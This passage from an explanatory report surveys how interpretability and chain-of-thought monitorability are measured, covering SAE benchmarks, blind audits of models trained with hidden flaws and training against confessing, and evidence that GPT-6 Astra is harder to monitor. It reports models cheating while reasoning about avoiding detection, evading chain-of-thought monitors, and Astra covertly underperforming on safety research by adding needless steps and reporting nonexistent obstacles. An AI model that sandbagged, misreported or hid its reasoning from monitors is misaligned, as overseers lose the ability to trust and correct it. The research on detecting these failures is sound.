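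A stricter test is to predict the exact output before making the change. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, because 7 + 5 is 12, but 30 + 47 doesn't. The researchers run the model on both sums and copy the activations that they think represent the carry from the second run into the first. If they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. They repeat this with many pairs of sums, and the score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

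### Scoring an explanation

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a score for written explanations of neurons. As Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes an explanation. A simulator then uses only the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of a text. The score measures how closely the predicted activity follows the real activity, for example by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

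Here is an invented neuron's activity on the sentence "In March the band may march", with the predictions from two explanations:

| Word | Real activity | "Names of months" | "Words spelled like months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| band | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| may | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| march | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.68 for the first explanation and 0.96 for the second. The first is partly right, but it misses that the neuron also responds to the two verbs. If the test had included only texts in which "March" and "May" were months, the two explanations would have scored the same.

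The score also depends on the language models that write and apply the explanations, so a better explainer could raise it without any change to the neuron. Simulating every activation takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often use a simpler task, such as asking a language model which of several passages will activate a feature.

### Scoring the autoencoder

Developers have mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. One check is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text. Suppose the model's average loss is 2.5 normally, 2.8 with the rebuilt activations, and 10 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.5), or 96%, of the performance lost by zeroing the activations.

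*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that scoring autoencoders on sparsity and reconstruction can reward a useless one. An autoencoder with infinitely many features could have a separate feature for every possible input. It could then rebuild the activations perfectly with only one feature active at a time, but it would explain nothing.

Their benchmark, SAEBench, therefore uses eight measures, including explanation scores. One tests whether a single feature can identify a known concept, such as whether a text is positive or negative. Another tests whether editing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. A third checks for gaps in features. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may miss a few of them because other features respond to those words instead.

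Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders and found that the best design depended on the measure. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse than some others at rebuilding activations but much better at keeping concepts separate. Lengthening the list of features generally improved explanation scores and rebuilding, but it made most designs other than Matryoshka worse at separating concepts. The researchers concluded that combining the eight measures into one score would not be meaningful, because the weights would be arbitrary.

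SAEBench compares tools applied to the same model. It isn't designed to show whether a new model is easier to interpret than an old one, and it would be hard to use that way. Several of its measures gave different patterns on a much smaller model, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the test concepts less well. So a new version could score higher because it represents professions or spelling better, even if its internals are no more orderly.

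### Finding the parts that do the work

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has two parts. One, which includes the carry-the-one test, checks whether a method can locate a particular concept. The other checks whether a method can find a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. One such task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

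To test a proposed circuit, the researchers leave it alone and replace everything else in the model with activations from a different sentence, one that calls for a different answer. They then measure the margin by which the model favors the original answer over the other one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit's margin − margin with everything replaced) / (whole model's margin − margin with everything replaced)

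Faithfulness in this sense is unrelated to the faithfulness of a chain of thought. If the margin is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything replaced and 3.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.9. MIB repeats this for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1, so a perfect score is an average distance of 0.

In GPT-2, a small, old model, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75 on sentences like the one about Mary, and the best method scored 0.02. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 on the harder of two sets of school science questions, and the best method scored 0.18. The methods clearly find real structure in the models, but less completely on the more realistic task.

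Sparse autoencoders did badly in the part about concepts. For the carry in addition in Llama 3.1, at the best layer, a method that searches directly for the hypothesized concept made the model give the predicted answer 65% of the time. Selecting ordinary neurons gave 58%, and selecting autoencoder features gave 55%. The best result still leaves about a third of the answers unexplained. The method may have missed some of the activations that represent the carry, or the model may not add in quite the way the hypothesis assumes, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

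*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, describes improvements on these results in both parts. Combining several methods helped find circuits, and more flexible, non-linear methods helped locate concepts.

### Meaningful-looking features in random networks

If explanation scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain the features. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

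A likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. The same word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find a feature for "dog". Such a feature is easy to explain but doesn't show what training achieved. When the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance, which fits this explanation.

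Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the explanation scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of abstract concepts. In random networks, they still responded to only one or a few words. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks was also wider in smaller models, and earlier research on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the scores but always comparing them with a random baseline.

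Korznikov and colleagues raised a different problem by randomizing part of the autoencoder instead of the model. Each feature has a direction, meaning the pattern of activations it stands for. In one version, training could turn each direction only slightly away from a random starting point. In others, the directions or the conditions that activate each feature stayed completely random. These partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones:

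| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with restricted directions is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the editing result counts against the idea that changing features will always expose meaningless ones. The editing test may be too easy to pass, because it uses training to choose which features to change. With tens of thousands of directions available, even random ones may contain a combination that works.

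The same researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features, which were the common ones. The fourth design found 43%, so the choice of autoencoder matters. But a problem that seldom affects a model's behavior could easily depend on features that all four designs miss.

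A few convincing features and a high average score are weak evidence that millions of other features are equally meaningful. Neither study shows that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is meaningless, however, and amplifying a random direction would be very unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge.

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, responds to such doubts by building the features into the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its researchers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that a tool applied after training can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. They labeled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions are an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. They report that its average benchmark performance is within roughly 10% of that of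 similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The exact sum shows whether a concept contributed to an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept's label is right, and it explains little when the unnamed remainder contributed most.

### Blind audits

A blind audit tests whether interpretability helps find problems. One team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to discover it. Amodei describes Anthropic's first such audit, in which the flaw was a hidden tendency to exploit loopholes in how people score the model. Three of four teams found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

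*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made audits repeatable by using an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The researchers created 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 flaws into it in four different ways. One version, for example, invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their flaws. The auditor investigates each model 16 times with each tool. It makes ten guesses about the flaw in each run, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right.

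The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the flawed model. It used another language model to write many varied openings, then had the flawed model continue them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

Tools that examine or change a model's internals had mixed results. On models that had learned their flaw from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. One tool, meant to make the models more honest by changing their activations, reduced the success rate across all the models to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to flaws they didn't have.

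In some cases, a model's internals can provide useful clues. For one model that was secretly skeptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two tools that used only varied prompts reached 15. For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, so the result depends on the auditor as well as the tool.

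Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training on one narrow behavior can leave an obvious trace in the activations. Even so, audits come closest to a score that could compare two versions of a model. A developer could plant the same flaws in both, give the same auditor the same tools, and report how often it finds them. This would take a lot of work, because the developer would have to train dozens of flawed copies of each new version and check that every flaw was equally strong in both versions.

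### Developers' goals and system cards

In his April 2025 essay, which Gülen reported on at the time in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, so the 2027 goal is considerably more ambitious than his own forecast.

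The essay doesn't specify which problems count or what detection rate would be reliable, so people may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal. On AuditBench, published in February 2026, the best tool found the planted flaw in only 58% of runs, with ten guesses allowed, and it wasn't an interpretability tool. Stronger auditors and newer tools may do better, but 58% is far from reliable. Amodei argued against laws that would make companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what such laws should require.

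In its recent system cards, Anthropic uses interpretability to investigate particular behaviors. The Claude Opus 4.6 card describes three methods as practical tools for this: sparse autoencoder features, maps of how features influence one another, and "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The card also covers experiments in which Anthropic tested for deception and other misbehavior while suppressing the internal signals of evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves worse without those signals, its good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test.

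Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the company's most capable model yet. *White-Box Interpretability*, notes on how Anthropic examined the model, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are explanations, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the explanation of the neuron for months. A feature named after guilt responds to certain texts, which is much weaker evidence of guilt than the name suggests. The same caution applies to the June card for Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive.

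A newer method trains Claude to describe its own activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions revealed internal reasoning about how to avoid detection. They also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. The second finding is easier to verify because researchers can change the data and see whether the problem goes away.

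None of these uses produces a score for how interpretable a model is, and no developer appears to publish one that readers could compare between versions. The closest figures in the cards measure behavior, such as how often a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. If that figure fell between versions, the new model might be recognizing fewer tests, or the tools might be missing more cases. The Mythos 5 card also introduces new measurements of evaluation awareness, which Anthropic would have to apply to older models before anyone could calculate a trend.

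## Whether a model's written reasoning stays a reliable guide to its behaviour

The easiest way to examine how a model reached an answer is to read its chain of thought, which is mostly in ordinary language. OpenAI depends on chains of thought for monitoring. Whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools, a system checks its written reasoning and actions for misbehavior. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought was a worse guide to its behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

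### Readable, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is readable if people can follow it, and faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect some property of the model's behavior. Suppose a student describes a patient and adds "my professor thinks it's measles", and the model answers "measles" only because of that remark. Its chain could have one of these properties without the others:

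- "The fever came before the rash, which points to measles" is readable but unfaithful, and it doesn't help an observer who wants to know whether the remark mattered.
- "prof>msl, ok" is faithful, but few people could read it.
- "The professor suggests measles. The fever came before the rash, so it's measles" gives the wrong reason, so it is unfaithful. A careful reader could still guess that the remark had an effect.

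Monitorability also depends on what the observer wants to know. A chain of thought might clearly show that a model cheated on a programming test but not show at all that a user's opinion swayed it.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, a researcher can ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint, and reports the share of switched answers where it does.

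Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices instead of mentioning the hints.

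Even a perfectly faithful model might not score 100%, because some answers change by chance. If 30 answers switch to the hinted option but 6 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 24 of the switches, so a faithful model would score 80%. But chance is unlikely to explain rates as low as 25% and 39%.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a better objection in July 2026. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to look for symptoms of measles and then reason honestly from what it finds. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Anthropic's percentages are therefore better read as how often models acknowledge the hint than as how often they reason faithfully. But an observer who needs to know about the hint still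 can't learn of it from written reasoning that leaves it out.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues differently each time. If it answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", something other than the stated arguments is affecting its answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

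### Cutting or altering the chain

A chain can also be unfaithful because the model's answer didn't depend on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changed too. Their changes included cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake into a step, and rewording the text (*Lie to Me*, 2026).

In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. If a researcher changes "the cans hold six balls" to "the cans hold seven balls" in the model's written reasoning, a model that relies on that reasoning should answer 12. If it still answers 11, it may have worked out the total without using the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is a good way to use the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this ambiguity because there is no mistake to correct.

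*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models in Lanham and colleagues' study could reach the right answer even after such changes. The study also found that larger, more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks tested. This is plausible because a larger model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. A model can therefore depend on its written reasoning for a hard problem and ignore it for an easy one, so a single faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used to measure it.

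### Asking a reader to predict behavior

Monitorability is easier to test than faithfulness because the tester only has to know what the model did, not why. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about it. The tester compares the monitor's answer with the known facts. The questions are of three kinds:

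- **Intervention:** did a change to the task, such as an added hint, affect the answer?
- **Process:** which method did the model use, for example which theorem in a math problem?
- **Outcome:** does the result have a certain property, such as code that cheats on its tests?

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

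*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these tests, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, and monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models received high grades for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks.

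These scores are encouraging, but the unfaithful chain about the fever and the rash could also score well on both qualities, because it is clear and gives a reader enough to arrive at measles. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their measure to track how design decisions affect a model's normal reasoning, alongside separate tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

### From Sol to Astra

In OpenAI's 2026 tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most chain lengths. The gap narrowed as chains got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote little or nothing. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

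Chain length doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In two environments, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions accompanied by a patient's opinion, Astra was harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains appeared unrelated to that change.

Astra's actions and final answers, however, were more revealing than Sol's. For example, Astra more often acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers to the health questions. But a monitor given everything, including the chain, still generally did worse with Astra.

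OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also measured abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. The table sets these beside two of OpenAI's alignment tests:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control of its chain, OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of its chain, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Math time horizon without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
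| Tasks flagged for serious misbehavior | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Runs that tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |

"Control" is how often a model follows an instruction about the wording of its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out incriminating reasoning. OpenAI's figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, since longer ones are harder to control. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time.

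The time horizon is a 50% horizon like METR's, but for contest math problems. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. AISI also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol. Astra's reasoning was usually understandable, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning than Sol's.

Astra improved on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that some of the evidence comes from reading Astra's chain of thought. For example, OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge serious misbehavior on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. If OpenAI's monitor were only 47% as likely to notice Astra's misbehavior as Sol's, that could explain the whole improvement. The test with warnings is better evidence because it depends on what the models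 did after they met an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message.

When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol in several tests. OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which models were told to evade detection, and it found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task within unrelated text. But it writes that if similar declines continue, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior.

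### Later evidence

Astra's chain of thought has also failed to explain behavior that nobody asked it to hide. On AI safety research tasks, OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors flagged nothing.

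OpenAI then tested Astra on matched coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task description mentioned safety research and about 16% when it mentioned improving capabilities. Marcus Williams of OpenAI wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy, and thought Astra might regard the tasks as suspicious without wanting to refuse them. Whatever the cause, comparing matched tasks revealed a problem that reading Astra's chain of thought had mostly missed.

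According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable in tests before release were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

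Exame reports that in one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Perhaps the chain contained plausible excuses, or the two related models shared blind spots. AISI couldn't check this with another company's monitor because OpenAI had temporarily required it to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains. The number of violations is unknown, and the miss rates don't account for false accusations, which may have been fewer when the monitor saw the chain.

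There is less evidence on Anthropic's models, and it doesn't show a steady decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares how well Claude models control their chains of thought. The more capable Mythos models usually have more control than the Opus models, but with the standard prompt Mythos Preview had more than the later Mythos 5.1. Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, but Astra has now caught up. Emmons and colleagues' 2025 results for Google's models measure legibility and coverage, so they can't be compared with either set of figures.

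### Reasons to expect further decline

The best-known danger is training pressure on the written reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, so the decline apparently has other causes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two indirect signs of low monitorability, which were how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Models did more without a chain of thought when their base model had lower perplexity, which is e raised to the average pre-training loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. If the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.3, perplexity falls from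 about 12 to 10. Pre-training aims to lower this loss, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Control increased during reinforcement learning in Astra, but researchers had reported the opposite effect only months earlier. In March, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reinforcement learning on checkable answers made control more than ten times rarer, and GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled just 0.3% of its chains at a length of 10,000 characters. GPT-5.2 Thinking, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used it and then used it four more times.

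OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, but calls both signs imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't be the whole explanation. By its estimate, the existing trend would have given Astra a math time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, far below the measured 30.9. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that passes a token through some of the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. OpenAI believes Astra's limited use of this design has done little damage. The 5-to-9-minute estimate is rough, and leaked problems could account for part of the difference, so the evidence for a cause beyond greater intelligence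 is suggestive at best.

Cost is another reason to shorten chains of reasoning. Inc. Russia notes that a small model with a long chain can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which customers have to pay for and wait for. The shorter output that OpenAI promised with GPT-6.2 is therefore good for customers, but it probably makes the model harder to monitor.

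### Reasons it may last

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so it still has to write out the steps of hard problems. Without a written chain of thought, Astra's estimated limit is math problems that take people half an hour. Even if that is accurate, the best models can now handle software tasks that take people many hours if the models can write as they work. AISI also found that Astra had considerably less control over what it wrote in its chain of thought when it reasoned for longer.

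Models' need for written reasoning to finish some tasks is probably the strongest reason for optimism, but it gives less protection than it seems to. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that a revolutionary can keep train times in a notebook without writing down the plot, so secret police who read the notebook wouldn't find the plot there. A model may likewise need written reasoning to finish a harmful task without needing to write down the harmful part.

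Developers can also avoid grading the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and independent groups called monitorability fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that scoring each step of a model's reasoning might make models safer even if it made them harder to monitor. And if OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra is accurate, avoiding grading is not enough to preserve monitorability.

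Further training may restore monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of post-training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. If four answers are equally likely, a chain that rules out two of them provides one bit of information, and a chain that settles the answer provides two. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one.

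The method made chains more monitorable in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged chains. It is not yet known whether it would work on a model like Astra. A chain can also predict an answer perfectly but leave out the reason for it. For example, "The fever came before the rash, which points to measles" makes it clear that the answer will be measles but omits the professor.

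## Whether models' internals become easier to understand as capability rises

The idea that better models are easier to understand can mean three things. The same tool may reveal more about a capable model than about a weak one. Tools may improve at least as fast as models, so that people understand each new model better even if its internals are messier. Or developers may be able to make a model both capable and understandable by training it for both. Any of these could be true without the others. So far, the evidence is mostly against capability alone making models easier to understand. It is more encouraging for models designed to be understandable, although much of it comes from measures the designers chose.

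### The same tool on better models

Zimmermann and colleagues, who tested image-recognition networks in 2023, began with two reasons to expect networks to become easier to understand with scale. A larger network has more neurons, so more of its features can have their own neuron. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which may mean they rely on features people would recognize.

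But more capable models may be no easier to understand. A larger network might use its extra neurons to represent more concepts, leaving as many concepts per neuron as before. Ordinary training also rewards only accurate predictions. As Madsen and colleagues point out, two equally accurate models can work very differently inside, and training doesn't favor the one that people would find easier to follow.

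In the 2023 test, people used example images to judge which of two new photographs activated a unit more. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, which had 89 million. Some pairs of networks differed mainly in one respect, such as being trained on 400 million images instead of 1 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

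None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, although the networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. ConvNeXt and ViT, the most recent designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, but most of the differences between networks were small enough to be due to chance. With 30 judgements on each of 84 units, the margin of error is at least 1.6 percentage points per network. The study could therefore have missed a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

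When the examples were synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate networks. The method for generating these images may explain part of the decline, because researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network but couldn't revisit every design choice. They also took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each building block, as earlier studies had, but took most other networks' units from a wider range of layers.

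Training the network ResNet-50 to resist deliberately misleading images did make a difference. That version performed better with synthetic examples than every other network except GoogLeNet.

The study tested only single units. If networks spread their features over many units, a large network could have clear features that this test can't detect. Even ConvNeXt-B is tiny compared with a modern language model.

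Comparisons of language models of different sizes give conflicting results, partly because they use different tools. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared two sizes of the ERNIE model, using methods that pick out the words behind an answer. The explanations scored better for the smaller model in every category except knowledge. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tested ways to find out which example in a prompt a model had relied on. Methods that calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the prompt tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model worked better. Unlike the sensitivity methods, however, asking became less reliable as the number of examples grew.

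The method in *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) generally worked better on larger models. It finds where a model internally reassembles words from fragments, so that developers can turn those words into single tokens. Across Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights, it reduced the number of tokens more as model size increased, except at 4 billion. But this is a narrow use, and it doesn't test whether people understand the larger models any better.

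The choice of method can also matter more than model size. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) studied models' written reasoning, not their internals. It found that a 70-billion-weight model did better than 7- and 13-billion-weight models on three of four measures. But with the paper's preferred prompting method, even the 7-billion model's reasoning was more interpretable than the 70-billion model's with other methods. Since the best tool can change with model size, a tool's success on a small model is weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

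### Whether tools keep up with models

Interpretability tools could keep up with models because developers can spend more computation on them and use stronger language models to name features. But there is probably also more to explain in a more capable model.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features, have grown much larger. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had over 30 million features, though even these probably cover only a small share of the model's concepts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder with the most features had the best explanation scores. But SAEBench showed that larger autoencoders also have drawbacks.

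Stronger language models also wrote better explanations in the 2024 study, up to a point. Explanations by Claude and by a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored about the same. But given the same explanations, stronger models scored higher at predicting when a feature would be active. A rising explanation score may therefore reflect a better explainer or grader rather than a model that is easier to understand.

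Circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, is harder to scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of several versions. One needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behavior. Anthropic's version, which showed how a familiar name can lead Claude to guess, works on commercial models. But it gives clean maps only for one prompt at a time, and it doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words. Researchers can't easily use a set of these maps to estimate how much of the model's behavior they can explain, because the estimate would depend on which prompts they chose.

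### Anthropic's global workspace

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that doesn't need a separate list of features. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a summary of the research, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the full paper. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, for the same token and later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts:

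J = average of (change at the final layer / change at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by the matrix J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging across contexts filters out effects that occur in only one. Anthropic calls the patterns that correspond to these words the J-space.

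The researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several kinds of recall seem to use the same pattern.

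They then removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning performance fell almost to zero. Yet these patterns make up under 10% of the model's internal activity and represent at most a few dozen concepts at a time.

This is a good reason for optimism about understanding capable models. If difficult reasoning has to pass through a small set of patterns that correspond to words, the part of a model that produces its most advanced abilities may be relatively easy to read. The lens should also be quick to apply to a new model, since nobody has to train an autoencoder or name its features.

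Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, including much of its ordinary language processing. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Harmful behavior that is just as automatic might not appear in the J-space either. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

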